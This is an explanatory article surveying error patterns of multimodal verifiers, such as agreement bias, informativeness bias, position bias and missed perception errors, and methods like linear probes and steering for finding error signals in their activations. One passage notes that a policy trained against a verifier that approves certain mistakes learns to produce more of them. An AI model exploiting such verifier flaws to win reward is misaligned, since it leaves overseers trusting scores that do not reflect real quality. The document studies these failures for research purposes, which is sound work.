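# Reasoning errors of multimodal verifiers and their internal representations

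## Multimodal verifiers and how their activations are studied

A multimodal verifier is a model that receives an image or screen recording together with a proposed answer, reasoning step or action, and returns a verdict on whether the proposal is right. These verifiers are usually vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also receive images, converted into vectors by a component called a vision encoder. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) formally defines a verifier for software agents and robots as a function that takes a task and a record of what the agent did. The function returns a real-valued score, which can be as coarse as 0 or 1, and optionally an output in another form, such as a written explanation.

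Verifiers often make the same few kinds of mistakes, such as approving too much or missing that a claim does not match the image. Behavioural tests can establish these patterns, but not what inside the model produces them. Researchers therefore study the activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, to find something that accompanies the mistakes and perhaps causes them.

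### What verifiers are used for

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among several answers to the same problem. A VLM randomly samples eight answers, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier for this and raised the overall score of the VLM InternVL2.5-8B on seven reasoning benchmarks by 8.4 points. *VRPRM* (2025), whose verifier reasons about the image before scoring, reports a rise from 36.9 to 58.7 on six benchmarks for a model of the same family and size. VisualPRM added 6.1 points on those six benchmarks.

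A poor verifier can make accuracy lower than using no verifier. In *MM-Verify*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question from a Qwen2-VL model on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Taking the most frequent answer, with no verifier, gave 61.1% accuracy. When an ordinary Qwen2-VL-7B chose among the answers, accuracy fell to 54.5%. When Sun and colleagues trained a copy of that model for verification, it reached 62.5%, only 1.4 points higher than with no verifier.

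A verifier's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training shifts a model towards outputs that score well. According to *StructReward* (2026), most such methods for VLMs give a whole response a single reward of 0 or 1 for its final answer. Rewards for single steps carry more information about where a response went wrong, but they generally require a learned verifier or extra computation. Argos, the verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025), also gives one reward per response, but combines several scores to produce it, including one for how accurately the reasoning refers to places in the image. In all these set-ups, if a verifier consistently approves a certain kind of mistake, training will make the model produce more of it.

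Some verifiers check the work of agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic checks on 120 completed tasks. A program that read the exact state of the application agreed with human annotators on 113 tasks, while a language model working from screenshots agreed on 95. But someone has to write such programs, and Andrade and colleagues use VLMs because neither scripts nor human annotators scale well to open-ended tasks. The verification system in *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a computer-use agent, agreed with humans in 83.3% of cases. Its false acceptance rate (approving something wrong) was 16.7%, and its false rejection rate (rejecting something right) was 18.4%.

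These figures depend on what counts as "right". *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the correct product but then meets a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. A verifier that approves this run has made an error only if runs are labelled by outcome, so the choice of label also affects any search for "errors" in the verifier's activations.

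### Three forms of verdict

VisualPRM scores a solution step by step. After each step the model predicts one of two tokens (a token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes): "+" for a correct step, "−" for an incorrect one. The probability of "+" is the score of the step, and the average over all steps is the score of the solution. Verifiers of this type go by the name of process reward models. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, use the same scheme and write the score as

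P(+ | I, q, s₁, …, sᵢ),

where I is the image, q the question and s₁ to sᵢ the steps so far. They used it to pick each next step as a solution grew, to score finished solutions in one pass, and to average the step scores of finished solutions; scoring finished solutions in one pass could beat picking step by step.

The labels used to train such a verifier affect what it learns to approve. Wang and colleagues had a model complete each partial solution 16 times and labelled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. A wrong step is therefore labelled correct if the model recovers from it even once. Ong and colleagues also had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, label the steps directly. *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) instead prompts an off-the-shelf VLM, without further training,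 in three roles that rate a step for support in the image, logic and relevance to the question. A calculation then moves the three ratings towards one another, and the system accepts the step if they are high on average and close together.

Other verifiers write a critique that ends in a verdict. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o critiques whose verdicts matched the known answer. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize both designs because scores come without explanation and written critiques tend to agree with the step under review, even when it contains a false statement like "The graph is a parabola". The difference between the designs matters in practice for studying activations. A step scorer gives its verdict in a single token right after the step, whereas a critique may go wrong hundreds of tokens before the verdict, which the model then bases on its own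 mistaken text.

Finally, a judge compares two answers. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives the judge a prompt, two responses and a criterion, and asks it to predict which response a person prefers under that criterion. One version of the task also allows a tie. Reward models typically learn from pairs like these, and *You Only Judge Once* (2026) points out that multimodal benchmarks also test them on pairs, even though choosing among many samples requires ranking them all. Because the judgment is relative, a judge can err even when both answers are correct, by preferring the worse one.

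### From a bar chart to a verdict

Suppose a verifier receives a bar chart with five bars and the claim "the third bar is the tallest". The fourth bar is slightly taller, so the verifier should reject the claim. Misreadings like this are common. About 86% of the incorrect steps in Ong and colleagues' training data were errors of perception, and 14% were errors of reasoning. However, roughly two thirds of that data consists of abstract visual puzzles, which may raise the share of perception errors.

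Suppose the verifier is built like LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with a simple design. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) gives the model's dimensions. Software first pads the chart to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, which can remove fine detail. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and computes a vector for each, 576 in all. A projector, which is a small two-layer network in this model, maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the tokens of the claim and of an instruction to answer "+" or "−". The sequence passes through the language model's layers, of which the 7-billion-parameter version has 32 according to *VIB-Probe* (2026). The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute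 a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The verifier has accepted a false claim if "+" gets a higher probability than "−".

Other models convert images into tokens differently. Gemma 3 splits an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL accepts images at their original resolution and merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. It also adds more visual vectors inside the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so altering the visual tokens only at the input does not control everything that comes from the image.

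### Hidden states and directions

At each layer the language model holds one vector for every token. This vector is the hidden state, and in a 7-billion-parameter model it has several thousand entries. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for analysing and altering language models, write the passage from layer l to the next (leaving out a rescaling step) as

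xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + attention(xˡ) + feedforward(xˡ + attention(xˡ)).

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's existing hidden state. A hidden state is therefore a sum of contributions from all earlier components, which makes it reasonable to look for a particular piece of information as one part of that sum.

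The token position matters as much as the layer. In models of this type, a token can draw only on tokens before it. When the image comes first, the hidden states at the 576 visual tokens are therefore identical whether the claim names the third bar or the fourth. A mismatch between chart and claim can affect the hidden states only once the claim has begun, and the last token before the verdict is the first that can draw on the entire input. Researchers who study verdicts often read the hidden state at that token.

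A direction is a unit vector u in the space of hidden states. The dot product u·h measures how far a hidden state h extends along u. If u·h tends to be larger for false claims about charts than for true ones, at some layer and position, then u may represent falsehood, at least for charts.

### Reading hidden states: probes and AUROC

The usual tool for finding such a direction is the linear probe, a classifier of the form

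p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and p is the estimated probability that h belongs to the class of interest. If w·h + b is 1.2, p is 0.77. Dividing w by its length gives the probe's direction. Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers because one can insert them at many places and take readings without affecting the model.

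To train an error probe for the chart verifier, a researcher runs the verifier on perhaps a thousand claims and stores the hidden state at one layer and position for each. The label y is 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was correct. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], while the verifier's parameters stay fixed. This loss has no local minima worse than the global one. Overfitting is a greater risk, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set, so the probe should be judged only on claims it was not trained on. The researcher usually repeats this for every layer.

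Researchers can also label the same hidden states by other properties, such as whether the claim is true or whether the verifier accepts it. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) did something similar with VLMs that answer questions about the number of objects in an image, rather than with verifiers. They trained probes to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong. Probing requires labelled data, which *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) names as the method's main drawback.

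A linear probe is almost guaranteed to succeed for one of these labels, "accept". A language model computes the score of each output token as the dot product of that token's vector and the last hidden state (after a rescaling). If "+" and "−" are the only options, the probability of acceptance is sigmoid((w₊ − w₋)·h), which has the same form as a linear probe. The final layer therefore has a direction for "accept" by construction, but no similar argument guarantees one for "wrong".

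Accuracy is a poor measure of an error probe, because errors are often rare. About 10% of the steps in the training data of Wang and colleagues are incorrect, so a detector that never reports an error would be right about 90% of the time. Many experiments therefore use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a probe gives two wrong verdicts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong verdict has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is the value for random guessing or a constant score.

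### Changing hidden states: steering and patching

Steering means adding a vector to hidden states while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αu, where α sets the strength. If the chart verifier then accepts claims it rejected before, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the direction u influences the verdict.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. A researcher could run the verifier on a chart where the third bar really is the tallest, copy the hidden state at one layer and position, and insert it into the run on the original chart. If the verdict changes from rejection to acceptance, that state carried something the verdict depends on. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses activation patching to locate where VLMs fail to combine text and image.

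All of these methods require access to a model's activations. The three verifiers that Rosset and colleagues compare run on GPT-5.2, o4-mini and GPT-4o, OpenAI models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read or alter. The experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. El-Shangiti and colleagues worked with versions of InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Ong and colleagues have released their verifiers with 3 and 7 billion parameters. How far results from models of this size apply to the larger closed ones remains an open question.

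### Two questions about verifier errors

Two questions about a verifier's hidden states are whether they reveal that its verdict is wrong, and whether the directions that reveal an error also produce it. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the answer to the first is yes. It reports that in text-only verifiers that check translations of problems into formal logic, probes recovered a signal about correctness that the verifiers' outputs did not use. The counting experiments are relevant to both questions. El-Shangiti and colleagues could detect many wrong counts from the activations, and steering along a direction from their count probe raised accuracy, while steering along random directions lowered it. But they computed the steering direction for each image from the correct count, so the result is evidence that the direction influences the answer, not a method for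 correcting a model when the correct count is unknown. They also steered along the direction for the count rather than the one that signals an error.

The two questions can have different answers. If the chart verifier errs mostly on crowded charts, a probe that detects only the number of bars would predict its errors quite well, but moving the hidden state along that probe's direction might not change any verdict.

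## The known error patterns of multimodal verifiers

Suppose the chart verifier accepts the false claim that the third bar is the tallest. One such error reveals little about its cause. The third bar may be only a pixel shorter than the tallest, so that almost any model would fail, or the probabilities of "+" and "−" may have been nearly equal, so that a slight rewording would produce a rejection. To establish an error pattern, a researcher makes a controlled change to the input and checks whether the verdict changes or stays the same as it should. Substituting a chart in which the third bar is the tallest should change the verdict, but recolouring the bars should not. If the verifier fails such checks across many cases, chance and difficulty become poor explanations.

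Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, built a benchmark on this principle. They applied nine kinds of change to 1,804 samples and tested 26 models, which score a single response from 1 to 10. Some of the changes remove or contradict evidence, for example by replacing the image with a black one, and the score should then fall. With y as the original score and ŷ as the score after the change, they measure the fall as

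BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y > 1.

BD is 1 if the score always drops to the minimum and 0 if it never drops. Other changes should not matter, such as adding a caption of the image to the question. For these they measure stability as

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

A good verifier needs high values on both, because erratic scoring alone would also produce a fairly high BD.

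GPT-5.1 had a BD of 1.0 when Lee and colleagues replaced the question with an unrelated one, but only 0.296 when they replaced the image with an unrelated one and 0.192 when they replaced it with a black image. A BD of 0.192 is equivalent to a score falling from 9 to about 7.5. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.955 and 0.912 under the same two image changes, so not all VLMs have this limitation.

Repeating a verdict also helps to separate systematic errors from random ones. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took majority votes over repeated verdicts from text-only verifiers. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Voting averages out random variation but cannot correct an error that a verifier makes every time.

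### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is a verifier's tendency to approve an agent's actions even when the agent failed. Andrade and colleagues measured it on about 1,300 runs in two simulated environments, VisualWebArena (a web browser) and OSWorld (a desktop computer). The verifier received the task and the whole run as a sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Partial successes counted as failures. The reference labels came from scripts with access to the true state of the environment, some of which the researchers first had to correct.

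The tests covered more than 13 model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 94% of the successful runs but also 45% of the failed ones. Rewording the prompt did not remove the bias toward approval. Across 28 prompt templates, verifiers approved about 70% of runs on average, while the scripts counted 57% as successes. Some of these templates included standard remedies, such as shuffling the order of the criteria.

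Random variation between samples does not explain the pattern. Over thousands of sampled verdicts on failed VisualWebArena runs, the probability of a correct verdict was just 48%. Majority voting can do little at that probability, and it raised the share of failed runs rejected only from 47% to 48%. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text, does not explain the pattern either, because the verifiers' input contained no text written by the agents.

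Andrade and colleagues propose self-grounded verification as a remedy. The model first receives only the task and the initial screenshot, and describes what a good run would look like. It then judges the actual run with this description in its prompt. The table gives percentages without and with this procedure.

| Verifier | Failures rejected | Successes approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 → 65 | 96 → 92 | 60 → 74 |
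| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 → 76 | 94 → 88 | 68 → 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 → 78 | 90 → 87 | 74 → 81 |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 78 → 87 | 86 → 85 | 81 → 86 |

Andrade and colleagues report the largest gains for GPT-4.1 mini, 25 points in failure detection and 14 in accuracy. Nearly every verifier also approved fewer successful runs, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to reject runs regardless of quality. But it is debatable whether all of those runs were successful. In one, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind and bought the first search result. The script passed this run, but the verifier rejected it because the agent had never checked that the item was the cheapest.

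The two-step procedure also helps when a verifier supervises an agent during a task. On VisualWebArena, an ordinary verifier raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, and a two-step verifier raised it to 54%. When a robot had to hang up a tool, the ordinary verifier lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step verifier raised it to 32%.

### Informativeness bias

Judges, which compare two answers, have a related weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes informativeness bias, the preference for an informative answer even when it conflicts with the image. An answer is informative if it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one example, a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly states that the image does not show the name, and the other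 gives an invented name that is supposedly inscribed on a bench. The model prefers the invented name, although it answers correctly when it receives the question directly.

To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which of two answers was more informative. They then divided the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where people had preferred the less informative one. The bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. With GPT-4o as the judge, the bias on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark was 85.3% − 26.3% = 59.0 points. Greater difficulty alone could not produce an accuracy as low as 26.3%, since random guessing would be right half the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the bias was 40.6 points.

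Overall accuracy obscures this because the less informative answer is better in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%, but it would be about 56% if the two groups of pairs were the same size. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by only one point. The judging prompt asks for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so some preference for fuller answers is legitimate, but the verifier errs when that preference outweighs a conflict with the image.

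If a model can answer the park question correctly when asked directly, its hidden states may also contain the right answer while it is judging. The correct answer does not prove this, because the direct question is a different input.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both candidate answers against the image and merge them into one reference text. The judge then compares the original answers with this text. BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight models and two benchmarks, and roughly doubled the time per judgment for the model they timed. GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where the less informative answer was better, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance.

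In a simpler version, closer to self-grounded verification, the model answered the question itself and used its answer as the reference. This improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs where informativeness misleads, but lowered its overall accuracy by 1.4 points because it also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. Writing down a standard beforehand therefore does not always make a judge more accurate.

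### Position and length preferences

A judge may also favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The standard test presents the same pair twice, in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, explain for text-only judges why one order is not enough. Let θ be the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and β its preference for whichever answer comes first. In their model, the log-odds of choosing A are

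2θ + 2β when A comes first, and
2θ − 2β when B comes first.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.6 in the first order and −0.4 in the second. Then θ is (1.6 − 0.4)/4 = 0.3 and β is (1.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.5, so the preference for the first place is stronger than the preference for the answer. From a single order, we can measure only the sum of the two. As a simplification, the model gives each judge one value of β for all pairs.

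Recent figures for position bias in text-only judges vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 pairs, verdicts were inconsistent when the order was reversed in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates include random variation, so they do not measure position bias alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (72%) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (59%). With so few questions, the result for GPT-4.1-mini is compatible with no preference.

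Verdicts that flip are also less reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four text-only judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it changed.

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) showed 22 VLM judges each pair of answers in both orders and defined position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. But if the better answer comes first in exactly half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, so its measured bias is zero. Counting how often the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped avoids this problem.

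Position bias also differs by model family when VLMs answer multiple-choice questions instead of verifying answers. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) measures this bias by dividing a model's accuracy when the correct option is in its worst position by its accuracy when the correct option is in its best, so 1 means no bias. LLaVA models scored between 0.33 and 0.67 and were always most accurate when the correct option came first, while Qwen models scored at least 0.85.

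A verifier that sees only one answer can still have a position preference when it chooses from a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated a five-point scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A verifier with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, the text-only verifier GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time. Because verifiers can prefer opposite ends of the list, researchers who report position bias have to specify which position the verifier prefers.

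Length needs a different control, since one cannot swap it between answers without rewriting them. Zou and colleagues measured how much more accurate a judge was when the better answer was the longer one. For GPT-4o the difference was 32.9 points, well below the 59.0 for informativeness. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Length therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the preference for informative answers. To show that length has an effect of its own, one would have to compare long and short answers that are equally informative.

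### Missed perception errors

A verifier can also approve a step because it overlooks a mismatch with the image. Kuang and colleagues looked for such cases in VisualPRM, Wang and colleagues' step-scoring verifier. They drew 50 random instances of wrong verdicts from VisualProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels for each solution step, and sorted the errors by hand. Excluding faulty labels left 57 steps.

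| Category | What happened | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Accepted a false description of the image | 20 (35.1%) |
| First-step bias | Gave a low score to a valid opening step, often a restatement of the problem | 19 (33.3%) |
| Knowledge error | Accepted a wrong fact or formula | 8 (14.0%) |
| Final-step bias | Gave a low score to a correct last step | 6 (10.5%) |
| Other | | 4 (7.0%) |

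With only 57 steps in the sample, the true share of perception errors could plausibly lie anywhere between about 24% and 48%, even if the steps were independent. Still, the analysis shows that verifiers err in both directions. The perception and knowledge errors were 28 false acceptances, while the first-step and final-step biases produced 25 false rejections.

Kuang and colleagues suspect that these false rejections come from the training labels. On a very hard problem, all 16 completions that determine a step's label may fail, so a valid first step gets the label "incorrect". This explanation is plausible, but sorting errors by hand cannot confirm it. A controlled test could attach the same restatement to easy and hard problems and compare the scores.

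The verifier TIM-PRM tries to avoid perception errors by using a separate tool to read the image without being shown the claim under review. To check "the graph is a parabola", it sends the tool the open question of what shape the graph has, then compares the reply with the claim. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 61.7 on VisualProcessBench, against 55.9 for VisualPRM, in macro F1, which weighs correct and incorrect steps equally. However, Qwen3-VL-8B without this training scored 61.1, so the comparison with VisualPRM overstates what the tool contributes.

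*Aha Moment Revisited* reports that VLMs trained with reinforcement learning verify their own answers poorly with respect to both the image and the text, so perception is not the only weak point.

### Which errors the test contains

How well a verifier appears to perceive depends on the false claims it has to reject. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) demonstrates this with a shell game, in which an object is hidden under one of three cups that then change places. The verifier checks a written list of the object's positions. It can reject a list that begins with the wrong cup from the first frames alone, but it has to follow the moves to reject a list that is wrong only in the middle.

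Weng and Huang tested six VLMs on this game and on a similar task with switches. Six of the twelve model-task combinations met criteria set in advance. In those six, the correct list outscored lists with a wrong start in 85–96% of comparisons, but it outscored lists that were wrong only in the middle in 46–58%, about as often as chance. One criterion required such a drop, so the six combinations are not a neutral sample.

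The low figure did not always mean the model lacked the ability. In a further test, Weng and Huang used pairs of videos with identical first and last frames and the same two candidate lists, but a different list was correct for each video. When they read the verdict directly from the answer-token probabilities, Qwen3-VL-32B got both videos right in only 9% of cases and usually chose the same list for both. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it got both right every time. Writing out the reasoning also raised GLM-4.5V from 9% to 90% and InternVL3.5-38B from 5% to 70%, but Molmo2-8B reached only 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

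On 400 natural videos, however, the model first has to find the relevant event. Reasoning lowered accuracy on these videos by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL when the false candidate denied that the event had happened. A model that fails to find the event tends to accept the denial.

InternVL was the best at rejecting false denials, but it kept most of that accuracy even without the video. Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on false denials therefore led to 54% accuracy on false details, compared with 63% when choosing by accuracy on false details (a difference of 8.9 points, 95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). False details were also the more realistic test, since 73 of 100 wrong answers from another VLM got the content wrong and only 3 denied the event.

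### Overlapping patterns and different verifiers

A single wrong verdict can fit several error patterns. In an example from Laskar and colleagues, two answers describe a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. The second is longer and more informative, but it includes an inscription, "WATSON BOWL", that is not there. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected this answer in English but preferred it in French, praising its detail. The French verdict alone does not show whether the model favoured length, detail or the second position, or misread the bench. The model's written explanation does not resolve this either, since it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

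Agreement bias and missed perception errors also overlap, because both raise the false acceptance rate. A verifier might approve a run in which an agent put the wrong item in a shopping basket because it failed to detect the item, or it might detect the item and approve the run anyway. Andrade and colleagues found that the errors that remained after self-grounded verification often came from weaknesses in how the models combine vision and language.

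Verifiers also differ in which cases they get wrong. Peng and colleagues compared three frontier models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, as text-only verifiers. The models checked whether research reports and records of coding agents met specific requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding.

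Even unrelated errors would overlap somewhat. If overlap means shared errors divided by all errors of a pair, two verifiers that each fail independently on 8% of cases would overlap by about 4%. The observed figures are higher, so some cases are hard for all three models, but most errors are specific to particular models. Faulty reference labels could not explain the low overlap, because they would tend to make all three models count as wrong on the same cases.

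The verifiers also made different kinds of errors. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. Lee and colleagues measured differences in how multimodal verifiers use images, which suggests that these verifiers' errors also differ, so comparable overlap figures for them would be valuable.

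"The verdict was wrong" is therefore a poor label for finding error directions in a verifier's activations. In Kuang and colleagues' sample, it would combine 28 false acceptances with 25 false rejections, which need opposite corrections. A probe trained on this label might still find something the two groups share, such as problem difficulty, but that would not be a direction for either error. A direction that fits one verifier's errors may also have no counterpart in another verifier, or in the same verifier when it reasons before its verdict.

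A direction can be matched with an error only if the error is specified precisely. For example, the chart verifier could be given the claim "the third bar is the tallest" with two charts, one where the third bar is slightly taller than the fourth and one where it is slightly shorter. The error would be to accept the claim for both charts. Because both charts in a pair come with the same claim, its length and wording can't explain the verdict within that pair. The charts on which the verifier fails may still be more crowded than those in other pairs, so the researcher also has to match the pairs for crowding.

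## What it means for errors to be linearly separable

Suppose a researcher has run the chart verifier on such matched pairs and stored one hidden state per verdict. Some of the verdicts were errors and the others were sound. The two groups of hidden states are linearly separable if there is a weight vector w and a number b such that

w·h + b > 0 for every h from an error, and
w·h + b < 0 for every h from a sound verdict.

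The points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. At any average of several points, plain or weighted, w·h + b equals the same average of its values at those points. So if an average of error states coincides with an average of sound states, no hyperplane separates the two groups, because w·h + b would have to be both positive and negative at that point. If both groups are finite and no such averages coincide, a separating hyperplane exists.

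Linear separability requires a probe AUROC of exactly 1, so a high score alone does not meet this definition. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had a small text-only verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, judge whether conclusions follow from premises. A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 but still misclassified about one in ten.

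Separability is also weaker than the claim that a particular direction represents the error. If one hyperplane divides two finite groups, a slightly tilted one does too, so more than one direction always separates them.

### Why separating the training data proves nothing

The definition applies to a given set of points, and in a large space almost any small set meets it. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. Take m points in n dimensions in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. There are 2ᵐ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these that are linearly separable is

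C(m, n) = 2 × [(m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n)].

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that no set of m points allows more than this, and that points in general position reach this maximum. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) adds one point at a time to derive the version for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops at n−1. If a labelling of the old points has a separating hyperplane that passes through the new point, shifting the hyperplane slightly can put the new point on either side, so that labelling produces two separable labellings of the larger set. Every other separable labelling produces one.

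For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. This pattern is called exclusive-or, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

If m is at most n + 1, the sum contains every binomial coefficient, and C(m, n) equals 2ᵐ. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have hidden states with 4,096 entries. In that space, any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is separable. A hyperplane can still reproduce practically every labelling of 7,500 points, exactly half of the labellings of 8,194, and practically none for 9,000. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives the general rule that the expected maximum number of separable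 random patterns is twice the dimension.

A researcher with a thousand hidden states could therefore label them "error" or "sound" at random and still find a hyperplane that separates the two groups perfectly. Because separating the training data proves nothing about errors, only results on verdicts the probe was not trained on can provide evidence.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with text-only models that solve mathematical problems, rather than with verifiers. They trained error probes on 100 problems, far fewer than the number of entries in a hidden state. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.918 in cross-validation, which scores each problem with a probe trained on other problems from the same hundred. It fell to 0.724 on 200 new problems. They had also used the cross-validation scores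 to choose the best layer, which biases those scores upwards. But for the 3-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.953 in cross-validation and 0.956 on new problems, so a probe trained on few problems can still work on new ones.

The number of separable labellings is lower when points are not in general position, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. If a thousand hidden states lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, almost no random labelling would be separable, so a perfect separation would be informative. This doesn't hold for states that lie only near such a subspace, because a hyperplane can exploit their tiny deviations from it. An easy check is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. If the probe also separates the shuffled labels, the original separation was uninformative.

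### Right candidates, acceptances and errors

A probe can have any of three targets, and it is easy to take a result about one for a result about another:

- y is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- v is 1 if the verifier accepts the candidate and 0 if it rejects it.
- e is 1 if the verifier errs, which means that y and v differ.

The error can be written as e = y + v − 2yv. Because e depends on the product yv, a probe for e can fail where probes for y and v succeed.

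In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) distinguish these targets for text-only verifiers of code. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". Test suites determined y. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, a linear probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden states predicted whether the program was correct (AUROC 0.844) better than whether the verdict was correct (0.699).

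A subspace that controls v does not necessarily carry information about e either. Campos and colleagues trained a six-dimensional subspace so that swapping the hidden state's components in that subspace between two inputs would also swap the verdicts. This worked in 91–95% of cases in layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss. But when they fitted a probe in this subspace on one programming language and applied it to another, it predicted whether verdicts were right with an AUROC of only 0.52–0.58, no better than probes in random six-dimensional subspaces. In Qwen3-Coder, subspaces with equally strong control over verdicts did carry information about errors.

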